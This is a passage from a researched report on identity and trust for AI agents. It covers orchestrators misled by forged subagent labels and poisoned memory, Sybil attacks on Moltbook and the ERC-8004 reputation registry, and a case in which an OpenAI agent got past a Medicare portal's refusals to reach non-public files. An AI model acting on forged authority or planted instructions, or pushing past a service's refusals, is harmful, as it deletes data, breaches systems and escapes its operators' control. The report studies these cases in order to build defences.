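The most effective false label concerned family, meaning whether a subagent came from the same line of models as the orchestrator. The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's answer in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed ones. The share of tasks in which that answer determined the action taken rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. Mao and colleagues attribute these changes to the labels alone, but in the examples they describe, the set of models behind the labels also changed, which may account for part of the difference.

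When another subagent contradicted the risky answer, the orchestrator still acted on the risky one in 72.0% of runs on average, with a range of 48% to 100% across the 16 systems. When the orchestrator had heard from all four subagents and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in only 25.0%.

The researchers tested three defences with one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3. They scored each defence on eight measures in each of the three harnesses, so each defence has 24 comparisons with the undefended system. The OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi columns show one of those measures, the harm left at the end of the task. Higher scores are worse.

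| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi | Comparisons that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 | |
| Hide the labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 | 20 of 24 |
| Prove that the labels are genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 11 of 24 |
| Check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 | 14 of 24 |

Hiding the labels was the most consistent defence. The orchestrator missed fewer risks and was less likely to keep trusting the same subagent after new evidence arrived. An unverified identity can therefore be worse than none, because a label gives the orchestrator a reason to trust a subagent, and an attacker can write the label. Without a label, the orchestrator has to rely more on the answers themselves. However, final harm rose slightly in two of the three harnesses when the labels were hidden, so this defence is supported more by better intermediate decisions than by better outcomes.

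More surprisingly, harm rose in every harness when the orchestrator received proof that the labels were genuine, though the increase in OpenClaw was tiny. Mao and colleagues explain that proof makes a label more persuasive. A genuine label shows which model a subagent runs on, but that model may still be following a poisoned file. Authentication does harm if whoever relies on it assumes that an agent with a proven identity is also behaving well.

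Hiding labels increased the average task time in OpenCode from 153 to 270 seconds, but barely changed it in OpenClaw. It also deprives the orchestrator of information it could use to give hard work to stronger models. The harness can preserve attribution by logging which subagent did what without showing the names to the orchestrator.

### Whether better models remove the problem

Newer models resist false authority more often. In Leong's sweep, later releases from the same company tended to refuse where earlier ones had complied, and Anthropic's models deleted nothing in more than 2,400 trials with openly forged authority. In TRUSTFORK, the stronger model of each family reassigned work more readily than the cheaper one after seeing contradictory evidence.

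The trend has exceptions. GPT-5.4 complied in every trial of the sweep, although the earlier GPT-5 never did. Behaviour can also vary under a single model name. In one test, GPT-4.1 complied in 1 of 126 trials on one of the provider's server configurations and in 16 of 74 on another. A model can also have this weakness despite a good safety score. Kimi-K3 left the least harm of the eight orchestrators in OpenCode, but it acted on contradicted risky answers in 92.0% of cases. An operator who finds no failures in one test therefore still knows little about how the model will respond to a different attack or behave in a later month.

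Better judgement can make a model more likely to say, correctly, that it cannot verify an unsupported claim of identity, as ChatGPT and Claude both did. This stops impostors without helping the real owner gain access. A service that has to act for some people and refuse others still needs a source of identity outside the conversation, however good its model becomes.

### Checks outside the model

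An outside check for Ash could be simple. The program that passes Discord messages to the model could compare the sender's account number with the owner's before allowing a shutdown or a change to the agent's files. The owner's number would have to be stored where Ash could not edit it. If it were in Ash's instructions, as Shapira and colleagues suggest, someone could replace it by persuading Ash to rewrite those instructions.

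Leong built and tested a more general version with three models. Every legitimate memory record carried a code computed with a secret key, and a program checked the code before the model saw the record. The program rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, unsigned, out of date or already used. A second program checked every deletion the model requested against a permission that covered only one folder. It blocked all 83 of the models' attempts to delete something outside that folder. Leong describes this as a test that the software works as designed, which is weaker than showing it would withstand a determined attacker.

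The checks interfered little with ordinary work. The models completed at least one deletion in 120 of 150 legitimate requests, and in 144 of 150 once Leong let them write longer responses. However, the operator has to distribute secret keys to every program that writes to the agent's memory. The operator also has to protect every other channel, because signing memory records does not stop false instructions that arrive in a tool's output. Cryptographic credentials can extend the same kind of proof to agents and principals in different organisations.

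In another 42 trials, a legitimate program signed a record whose content came from an attacker, and the system already had valid permission for the folder the attacker named. The models deleted files there in 31 trials. Both checks passed because the signature was genuine and the files were in the permitted folder, but nobody entitled to those files had asked to delete them.

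## Moltbook and ERC-8004: agent communities where a new identity is free

A credential can show that the same agent has come back, but not that two agents belong to different people. Services that count votes, average reviews or give each user a free allowance rely on each agent belonging to a different person. Two systems that opened in the last week of January 2026 let anyone create as many agents as they liked. One party could pose as many both on Moltbook, a social network that checked very little about its agents, and on ERC-8004, a public registry on several blockchains that gave every agent an identity backed by a cryptographic key.

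### How an agent joined Moltbook

Matt Schlicht, an AI entrepreneur, launched Moltbook as a Reddit-style forum where agents would post, comment and vote while people only watched. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, as Huamani reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (2026). Ash, in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, ran on the same program.

An owner began by sending the agent a link to an instruction file. Willison, a British software developer, reproduced the file's commands, which told the agent to download further instructions and register an account. In a copy of the file on Playbooks, a website that lists such files, the registration request contains only a name and a description. Moltbook replied with an API key, a link for the owner and a verification code. The account became active after the owner opened the link and posted a verification message on X. Another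 copy of the file, on ClawHub, adds an email check before the X post.

This procedure tied an agent to someone who controlled an X account, but one owner could claim many agents. The procedure did not test whether a language model was writing the posts, so anyone with a key could write a post by hand and submit it the way an agent would.

### The exposed database

Within days of the launch, researchers at Wiz were reading Moltbook's whole database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the public website's code contained a key to the database, which was hosted on a service called Supabase. Publishing such a key is safe if the database has rules about which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had not set any, so anyone with the key had access to the whole database.

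The database held about 1.5 million API keys for agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. In some conversations, agents had sent each other keys to OpenAI accounts. Moltbook's keys were bearer tokens, so a stranger who copied one could post as that agent. Strangers could also edit other people's posts without any agent's key. Wiz proved this by editing one after Moltbook had already blocked access to the most sensitive tables. Moltbook closed the last gap a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact on 31 January. The missing database rules would have prevented the breach without any change to how agents proved their identity.

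A table of owners listed only about 17,000 people, or one for every 88 agents, and Wiz concluded that Moltbook was largely people operating fleets of bots. The ratio is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register 1 million accounts, while eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* gives the number as 500,000. If the 1.5 million included all of Nagli's accounts, everyone else averaged between 29 and 59. Moltbook also issued a key before anyone had claimed the agent, so some accounts may have had no owner. Nagli's experiment shows that one person could create at least several hundred thousand accounts, because Moltbook did not limit registrations.

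### What the public posts could reveal

Several teams then used Moltbook's public posts to look for accounts that were not independent. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) examined nine days of activity and found at least one sign of coordination in 3,734 of 27,270 agents (13.7%). They looked for identical posts under different names, agents active in the same ten-minute periods, names that differed only in a number, and agents that replied to themselves. For example, 141 agents had numbered names beginning with "coalition_node_".

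An agent that replies to itself may be the only one its owner has, so self-replies are weak evidence of coordination. Excluding all 1,183 such agents still leaves 2,551 that showed other signs, or 9.4% of all agents. Identical posts can also mislead. The largest apparent operation posted one text 2,411 times under 136 names, but the text was an instruction for creating units of a crypto token, and unrelated owners who wanted the token could have posted it too. However, an operator who gave each agent a distinct name, schedule and style would have left none of these signs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nearly one agent in seven belonged to a coordinated campaign, but the true share could be lower or higher.

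Vote totals are also a poor guide to the number of participants. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, but only about 27,000 agents appear in the data for those nine days. The extra votes may have come from silent accounts or from a flaw in the voting system, which one agent had publicised along with code for sending 50 votes at once.

10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) attributes 7,179 spam posts on 31 January to two accounts, probably run by one operator. Of these, 4,999 appeared within one minute. Some of the others imitated hidden system instructions so that agents reading them would give upvotes and follows. 10a Labs describes this as people bypassing Moltbook's agent verification, but also reports that the verification test, a CAPTCHA for agents, arrived only in early February, after these posts. The test would have been a small obstacle anyway, since a person can solve it by hand or pass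 it to a language model. A cap on posts per account would have stopped this spam, at least until the operator registered more accounts.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to separate agents running by themselves from agents that people were prompting. OpenClaw agents check Moltbook at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so Li expected an agent left alone to post at a steady pace. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counted as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which Li counted as human-influenced.

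Irregular timing can have other causes, however. An agent that checks every four hours and posts at random on half of those occasions would get a result of about 0.71, outside the autonomous range, even though nobody had prompted it. An outage can raise the result further. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours in early February, and an agent with nine gaps of four hours and one of 44 would get a result of 1.5 unless the calculation excluded the outage.

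Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, and 82% of agents had posted too little to classify. Neither the wording of posts nor the owners' profiles matched the timing groups. The main support for the method is the outage, after which owners had to set up their agents' access again. But Li gives contradictory accounts of what happened next, reporting both that human-influenced agents returned first and that autonomous agents resumed before human operators did.

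Counting operators was just as hard. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li analysed. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests a single script. But their comments varied more in content than other agents' comments did, so Li also considers it possible that the accounts had several operators.

Public data is not enough to determine whether a group of accounts belongs to one party, or whether a person or a model wrote a given post. Moltbook's private records of logins and network addresses might help identify accounts run by the same party, but they would be less useful for telling a person's posts from a model's, since an owner and an agent can use the same computer and key.

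### Why more identities defeat limits and votes

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) analyses the underlying problem. In a network where no central authority certifies the members, a computer can identify the others only by their messages. It can check that each message carries a valid signature, but an attacker can pose as a thousand members by generating a thousand key pairs and signing with each.

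The computer could also require work, such as solving a hard puzzle within a minute. An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can then pass as 1,000 members. The computer also has to test everyone at the same time, or the attacker can use one machine to pass the test for one identity after another. Existing members could vouch for new ones, but this fails once the attacker controls enough of them. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the members' resources are and how well they coordinate.

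This result is directly relevant to what *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls open environments, where agents operate through public infrastructure with no central governing authority. Moltbook had an operator who could have restricted registration, but a permissionless registry is designed without one.

If a service allows each agent r requests a day, a party with m identities can make m × r. With a limit of 100 requests, a party with 1,000 identities can make 100,000 a day, even though the service correctly enforces the limit on each identity. Extra identities can also swing a vote. If 50 honest agents vote against a proposal, 51 false ones can pass it.

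Charging for each identity can make false accounts unprofitable. Suppose each request yields a record that sells for one cent, so an identity limited to 100 requests a day earns $1 a day. If identities are free, every additional one is profitable. If each costs $5 and the service closes false accounts after three days, the attacker loses $2 per account. But if the accounts survive for ten days, the attacker makes $5 on each. The price therefore has to exceed what an identity can earn before it is closed. A service can achieve this by raising the price, lowering the request limit or detecting false accounts sooner.

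The cost of rigging a vote also depends on the number of honest voters. If each identity costs $5, an attacker can outvote 50 honest voters with 51 false identities for $255, which is worth paying if winning brings in $1,000. Outvoting 500 honest voters would take 501 identities and cost $2,505, more than the attacker would gain. Honest voters pay the fee too, and the group of 50 would pay $250 in total, almost as much as the attacker.

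### Why newcomers must start with less trust

A party that uses only one identity at a time can still exploit free identities by cheating, dropping the name and returning under another. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Everyone can see the past behaviour attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free. Members come and go, and they occasionally cheat by mistake.

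Suppose an agent's owner can make $10 more by cheating a customer than by doing the work. If customers trust a new name as much as an old one, the owner can cheat every customer and register a new name each time. Now suppose an agent with a new name has to complete 20 jobs at $1 below the usual price before customers treat it like one with an old name. Starting over then costs $20, so the owner loses $10 by cheating a customer and registering again.

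Honest newcomers also lose the same $20, which is the social cost in the paper's title. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement in their model can sustain much more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues". If a community readily trusts newcomers while new names are free, its members have an incentive to cheat and return under another name.

They also considered two ways to let newcomers be trusted sooner. An entry fee makes replacing a name expensive, but it also keeps out honest people who expect to earn less than the fee. An intermediary can instead give each person a single name that they cannot replace, using cryptography so that even the intermediary doesn't know which name went to whom. For agents, anonymous tokens can similarly limit how many identities each party holds.

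### ERC-8004: a verifiable key for every agent

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and soon afterwards on BNB Smart Chain and Base. An account on these networks is controlled with a private key, and the network carries out an instruction from the account only if it is signed with that key.

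When an owner registers an agent, the identity registry creates a token that records the agent's number and the owner's account. The token can link to a file that lists the agent's name, its services and the addresses where other agents can reach it. Only someone with authority over the token can change the entry. To change the account that receives the agent's payments, the owner must also prove control of the new account with a signature. This is much stronger proof of control than Moltbook had, because there is no central database of agents' keys to leak. But the registry does not record which person or company is behind an account, and anyone can open another account by generating another key.

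A second registry stores reputation. Any account can file feedback on an agent, except the agent's owner or authorised operator. Each record contains a number and up to two labels for what the number measures. It can also link to evidence, such as a receipt for a payment. A buyer can get the average from the registry, choosing which reviewers and labels to include. The ban on self-review applies only to the owner's registered accounts, so the owner can still review the agent from a new account.

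The designers knew about Sybil attacks. The specification warns against averaging all reviewers' scores and leaves outside rating systems to determine which reviewers are trustworthy. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li et al., 2026) reports that no such system exists yet. A planned third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, had not launched on any of the three networks when the study's observations ended.

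### What the registry contained

In their study, first published in June 2026, Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and feedback record on the three networks up to 13 May. They also gathered the linked files and records of network fees and related payments. The data covered 173,473 agents and about 155,000 feedback records.

Only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that declared a service, so most offered nothing a buyer could use. Counting the accounts that own agents does not reveal how many parties are behind them. More than 49,000 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, have the same one-sentence description of a trading agent. One party may control many of the accounts that own them, or many people may have used the same tool. Ownership on that network may therefore be more concentrated than it appears from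 the accounts, the top 1% of which hold 12.1% of agents. Counting registrations can instead make ownership look more concentrated than it is. One account on Base registered 6,975 agents but transferred 6,909 of them to other accounts.

On each network, at least 98.7% of feedback records linked to no payment or task that could support them. The median cost of filing a record was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base.

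An attacker needs few such records to raise an agent's average. If an agent has n ratings averaging a, reaching a threshold t takes n(t − a)/(100 − t) ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings and an average of 80 needs four perfect ratings to reach 90, which would cost about one cent on Base. For the median rated agent on each network, one perfect rating was enough. The attacker can use a single account, because one reviewer can rate the same agent repeatedly. One reviewer on Base filed 1,181 records about a single agent.

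Destroying a reputation is even easier, because the registry accepts ratings far outside the range of 0 to 100. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 records with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about minus 155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

On Base, the median agent with payments the researchers could attribute had received $0.70, about 259 times the price of one false record. That sum is small, and past payments are only a rough measure of what an attacker could gain. A buyer that relies on a score for a large purchase could have far more at stake. *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' payments, notes that ERC-8004's reputation mechanism does not limit the amount at risk.

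### Removing the suspected Sybils

To find reviewers that might belong to the same party, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's account got its first funds. A new account usually needs some of the network's currency to pay fees. If several reviewers' first funds led back to the same account, the researchers flagged those reviewers as Sybils. They then recalculated the agents' scores without the flagged feedback:

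| Network | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents left with no feedback | Agents that lost only some feedback | Median change in their scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.6% | 15.8% | 164 | Down 11.0 points |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | 154 | Up 9.1 points |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | 2,677 | Up 0.2 points |

The study's summary gives slightly different shares of agents left with no feedback: 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%. The main effect on BNB Smart Chain and Base was still that most scores disappeared.

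Flagged feedback inflated scores most among Ethereum agents with a valid file and a declared service, the ones a buyer would be most likely to consider. For the 144 of these agents that also had other feedback, removing the flagged feedback lowered scores by a median of 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues see this as a sign that attackers chose valuable targets. The figure does not describe ERC-8004 as a whole, however, because flagged feedback on BNB Smart Chain had lowered scores. Much of it came from a group of 20 reviewers that repeatedly gave a score of 70, which looks more like automated filler than promotion.

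Accounts that share a source of funds may still belong to different people. For example, unrelated customers of a currency exchange may all receive their first funds from the exchange's account. But there is little doubt that some groups of accounts are under common control. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All 800 reviews had valid signatures, and all but one of the accounts then became inactive.

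### What would make false reviewers scarce

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the reputation registry, including replacing the average with a median so that no single extreme number can decide the score. To control a median, an attacker has to file about as many reviews as everyone else combined. At the price on Base, outnumbering all 1,552 reviews of the most-reviewed agent would cost about $4. Limiting each reviewer to one vote would force the attacker to open an account for every review, but accounts are also cheap.

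Requiring proof of payment would block reviewers who had never dealt with the agent if someone checked the proof, but at present nobody does. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the records that declared a payment and the same share of the records with no evidence. Even a real payment can mislead, because a party that controls both the buyer and the seller can pay itself and lose only the fees.

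The registry could also limit the combined influence of all reviewers with the same source of funds. This would have given the 80 accounts on Base the influence of one reviewer, but an operator could avoid the limit by funding each account through a different route. Honest reviewers who used the same exchange would also have to share one limit.

Reviewers could instead put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes the review. This comes closest to the price per identity in the voting example, because a larger deposit would make influence more expensive. But someone would have to judge the disputes, and few honest customers would lock up money to review a 70-cent service.

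The proof that a reviewer holds a particular key already works, so none of these changes would strengthen it. A buyer can verify that 80 accounts signed 80 reviews, but when anyone can create more accounts freely, one party may own all 80. Moltbook could have imposed some limit more easily than ERC-8004 can, because it already had a list of owners. If it had counted votes and posts per owner, Nagli's agents would have shared one person's allowance, although an owner could still have gained more by opening more X accounts.

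## The Medicare portal breach: tracing an agent's action to a responsible party

In June 2026, an AI agent run by OpenAI reached non-public files on an Australian government website. The government learned of this in September from an OpenAI email. Official statements do not say whether the agency responsible for the website could have found out on its own whose agent it was.

### What the agent reached

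The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, run by the government agency Services Australia. Anyone can use it to generate reports on spending under Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In *Press conference* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The portal repeatedly blocked the agent, which then tried other ways to get the information. It reached public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

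Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. According to the article, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

The direct harm appears to have been small. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said that the data consisted of aggregated statistics and that the agent had accessed no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI told the agency by email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. It said it had found no evidence that the model accessed personal information or credentials.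 However, iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* contradicts the email on credentials. The disagreement matters because anyone with a working credential can return looking like a legitimate user.

Some security researchers doubted that the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the portal had needed no login for over a decade and still admitted guests without credentials after an upgrade in March 2025 added a login page. The files the agent wrote might have been chart images, which the portal produced for any visitor. The documents released in November weaken this explanation. OpenAI had reported a security vulnerability by email, and Services Australia's staff had confirmed by 15 September that one existed. Guest access doesn't rule out a vulnerability, because a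 website can let everyone read its reports while keeping other files private.

### Why the government learned only in September

The breach took place on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. By OpenAI's account, a July incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, led the company to check its past training and test runs, and it discovered the breach in mid-August. The documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare case slightly earlier, by 12 August. The team emailed Services Australia on 10 September. OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 29 of the 83 days before it sent the email.

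According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for the unauthorised access and for how it responded.

The news was delayed further after OpenAI sent the email. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) notes that the company sent it to a general address. Services Australia used that inbox for security tips from the public and checked it once a day. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. Albanese complained that the notice was late and that OpenAI had sent it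 to a public mailbox. The complaint about lateness is stronger, because the mailbox existed for such reports and the agency was responsible for part of the delay after the email arrived.

Albanese disclosed the incident on 24 September, Australian time. He announced a taskforce to review how the government handles AI-related cyber incidents, referred the matter to a parliamentary committee on AI, and sought advice on whether to involve the federal police. The portal was offline by the next day. OpenAI then set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk and named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry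 on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### What the portal could see of its visitor

Officials have not said whether the portal's logs recorded a network address belonging to OpenAI, whether the agent gave a name, or whether anyone noticed the blocked requests at the time. Neither the government nor OpenAI had released activity logs when Martin wrote in late September.

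OpenAI traced the visit to its agent by searching its own records, which covered billions of runs. Services Australia depended on OpenAI to keep those records, search them and report the result. If the operator had kept no logs, or had chosen not to report the breach, the agency might not have learned of it.

Outsiders can sometimes trace requests to a company's agents. According to Martin, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, used public records from a website-scanning service to link probes of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two American sites to OpenAI's agents. But Transluce's *Incident Investigations* also lists suspected agent searches of newspaper archives with the note "Model and operator unknown". An investigator who can see the requests still needs a way to link them to a particular agent, and that agent to a person or company.

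### Identity binding, agent IDs and certification

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, use "identity binding" to mean authenticating a legal identity, such as a person's or a corporation's, and then linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to the licence plates and registries that connect cars to drivers.

The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it only to authorised parties, much as internet providers can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. A service might otherwise learn only that some real person is responsible for the agent. At the Medicare portal, such a scheme could have worked like this:

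1. OpenAI proves to the intermediary that it is the company it claims to be.
2. The intermediary issues a credential that carries a reference number but not OpenAI's name, and OpenAI attaches it to the agent's requests.
3. The portal checks the credential and stores the number with each request.
4. Services Australia notices a suspicious request and sends the number to the intermediary, which names OpenAI if the rules allow it.

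The agency could then have contacted OpenAI in June, but only if someone had noticed the requests. Otherwise the number would have stayed in the log until OpenAI's email arrived. Identity binding also would not have shortened the delay of at least 29 days between OpenAI learning of the breach and the government learning of it.

Services with user accounts already have a partial substitute, because they can trace an agent's actions to the account it used. The portal couldn't rely on this for guests, who didn't need an account. Chan and colleagues also point out that an account may lead only to a pseudonym.

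Identity binding carries risks even when the identity stays private. The intermediary has to collect personal information, which attackers may steal. People who fear exposure may also be less willing to report wrongdoing or express new ideas. For these reasons, Chan and colleagues do not recommend binding for every use of agents. On a portal of public statistics, binding would expose most visitors to these risks for access to figures that the government wants the public to see.

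An agent ID has a narrower purpose than identity binding. It identifies which running instance of an agent made a request. At minimum, it is a unique identifier with cryptographic protection against forgery, and it can link to the bound identity of the responsible party. If every service recognised the same ID, investigators could follow one agent across services. The agent in this case tried the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before the Medicare portal, so with a shared ID the two agencies could have matched their logs. An OAuth token doesn't allow this because it works only for a particular service. An ID could also connect subagents to the agent that created them. However, attackers could steal IDs, or use leaked records of an ID's activity to choose valuable targets.

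Certification adds checked claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use, how much autonomy it has and how it handles sensitive data. A certificate could have shown the portal that this agent lacked the usual safeguards. The value of a certificate depends on the certifier. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Edelman that found websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than those without one.

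### Why a model's name does not establish liability

Courts also need the link between an agent and a person. Negligence is, roughly, harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that nobody can begin to assess human negligence without first identifying the AI that acted and linking its actions to the human who sent it. They call this link "thin identity".

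They illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A user asks an agent to speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and consults an outside network-mapping service and agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI visits the user because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The logs show that an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections.

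That name suggests which company developed the model, but not who gave the agent its instructions. The user, the mapping service or a stranger could have been running it, and another agent could have used the name falsely. Even a verified model name wouldn't show who gave the instructions, because many customers use the same model. The investigators need to know who was running this instance, and for whom.

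Responsibility was unusually easy to trace in the Medicare case because OpenAI had developed the model, was running it, and had set the task for its own research. The model was also internal, so its verified name would have identified only OpenAI. If a customer had run the same task on a public model, the name would have led investigators to the developer, which would then have had to search its customer records. For a model that anyone can download and run, the developer might have no such records.

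A legal case requires more than identifying the responsible party. Services Australia learned on 11 September whose agent it was, but almost two weeks later officials were still asking whether anyone had broken the law. To judge negligence, they would also need to know what OpenAI could have foreseen and what precautions it took before giving internet access to an agent that lacked the usual safeguards. Services Australia could, however, repair its portal without knowing who had exploited it.

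Arbel and colleagues warn that people have a reason to make their agents hard to trace, because even careful users risk liability when an agent makes a mistake. OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach, though late, which shows that some operators will do so despite the risk of liability. But a system that relies on such disclosures will still miss the operators with the strongest reasons to stay hidden.

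Arbel and colleagues go further and argue that holding humans liable will not be enough, because a human may be bankrupt, in another country, or unable to foresee what an agent will do. They want the law to give agents themselves incentives, which requires "thick identity", a way to distinguish lasting AI actors with coherent goals. They propose a new kind of company, run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans, that could hold property and be sued. The Medicare breach gives little support for this larger step. OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend, but the company controlled their training and internet access, so holding it liable could still encourage better precautions.

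### The principle of traceable identity

Researchers, AI companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 included traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, each agent has a unique identifier that others can verify. It also has credentials that are limited in scope and time and that the agent cannot transfer. Together these should let others check who they are dealing with, trace actions afterwards, and intervene when an agent malfunctions. The guidance divides the work among four groups:

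- Model developers supply verifiable information about a model's origin and capabilities, and announce significant changes so that others can check it again.
- Agent developers build the systems that issue credentials and authenticate agents, including proof of who authorised an agent and for what.
- Deployers, the organisations that put agents to use, set identity rules for their own circumstances and renew or withdraw credentials.
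- Cloud platforms tie credentials to a trusted computing environment, so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere.

Organisations also need to decide whether an agent's credentials expire if it keeps running after the user session that authorised it ends. When a system creates and destroys agents rapidly, giving each one a permanent credential is impractical.

OpenAI was the model developer, agent developer and deployer in the Medicare case, so most of these duties would have fallen to one company. The guidance has no legal force and assigns no duties to services such as the portal. An identifier helps with attribution only if the service records it, so even if OpenAI had followed the principle fully, Services Australia might have been unable to identify the agent from its own logs.

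### Agents that do not present an ID

The most serious objection to traceable identity is that an ID requirement could burden well-behaved agents while missing the ones that cause harm. A hostile operator will not give its agent an accurate ID, and a malfunctioning agent may fail to present the one it has. The objection applies differently to these two cases.

In the Medicare case, the operator was an identifiable company with no apparent wish to attack Australia. It could have attached the ID outside the agent's control, at the point where requests left its network, much as some operators already sign their agents' requests to websites. Then, even if the agent ignored the portal's refusals, it could not have removed the ID. But if an agent sends a request through another website, the ID may reach that website and not the final destination. A hostile operator could also leave the ID out,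 because it controls its own network.

Chan and colleagues' proposals suggest that services can treat agents without an ID more cautiously. A certification system could warn others about agents that lack certain safeguards, just as browsers warn about websites without an encrypted connection. A service could also watch for visitors that act faster than people do, then monitor them more closely or restrict what they can use. A hostile agent could still refuse to identify itself, but it would get less access.

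The reply works best for services that deal only with agents or give them a separate entrance. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an ID requirement is harder to impose where ordinary software also makes requests, because that software has no IDs. The Medicare portal was open to both agents and ordinary software. Its guests could include a journalist with a browser or a researcher's download script, and neither would have had an agent ID. If the portal had turned away everyone without one, it would have stopped serving much of the public.

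The portal could have applied milder restrictions, such as a lower rate limit for unidentified visitors or an alert after repeated refusals. An alert might have led someone to notice the breach in June. But the portal was already refusing some of the agent's requests, and the agent got past those refusals. The vulnerability might have let it get past a stricter rule for unidentified visitors too. Repairing the vulnerability, or keeping the non-public files off a public server, would have protected them from visitors with or without an ID.

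## Delegated credentials: proving on whose behalf an agent acts, from logins to payments

An agent ID can lead investigators to the party running an agent, but it doesn't show that anyone asked the agent to do what it did. Only the principal, on whose behalf the agent acts, can supply that proof. Many people instead give the agent their own password or a long-lived key, so the service cannot tell the agent from the principal. The alternative is a credential that names both and limits what the agent may do. Payments are the most demanding case, because the credential may have to authorize one exact purchase.

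### Giving an agent one's own login

Suppose a user wants an agent to book a return flight to a conference for no more than $600. The agent has to read the user's calendar, compare fares and pay. The quickest setup is to give the agent the user's calendar and airline passwords and a credit card number. If the agent then books a flight for the wrong week, the airline's records show that the user booked it.

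NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* treats this as a new case of an old mistake, sharing passwords. Security staff have warned against it since passwords were first used, because a shared login doesn't show who took an action. This matters most where one side may later have to prove that the other agreed, as with financial transactions and health records. If a user disputes the flight, neither the user nor the airline can show whether the user or the agent booked it.

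Long-lived keys are also risky because anyone who finds one can use it, and developers often leave them unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design for safer agent credentials, cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in 2025. Of these, 24,008 were in MCP configuration files, and 2,117 of those (about 9%) were valid. Each valid secret could give a stranger access to a real service.

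Attackers have already used such secrets on a large scale. In 2025, someone published malicious versions of the software build tool Nx that collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malicious code also used AI tools it found on those machines to search for secrets. A self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud stole tokens for GitHub and for npm, a public library of software packages, and used them to publish copies of itself in packages its victims maintained. Long-lived tokens made this easy because they worked from any machine.

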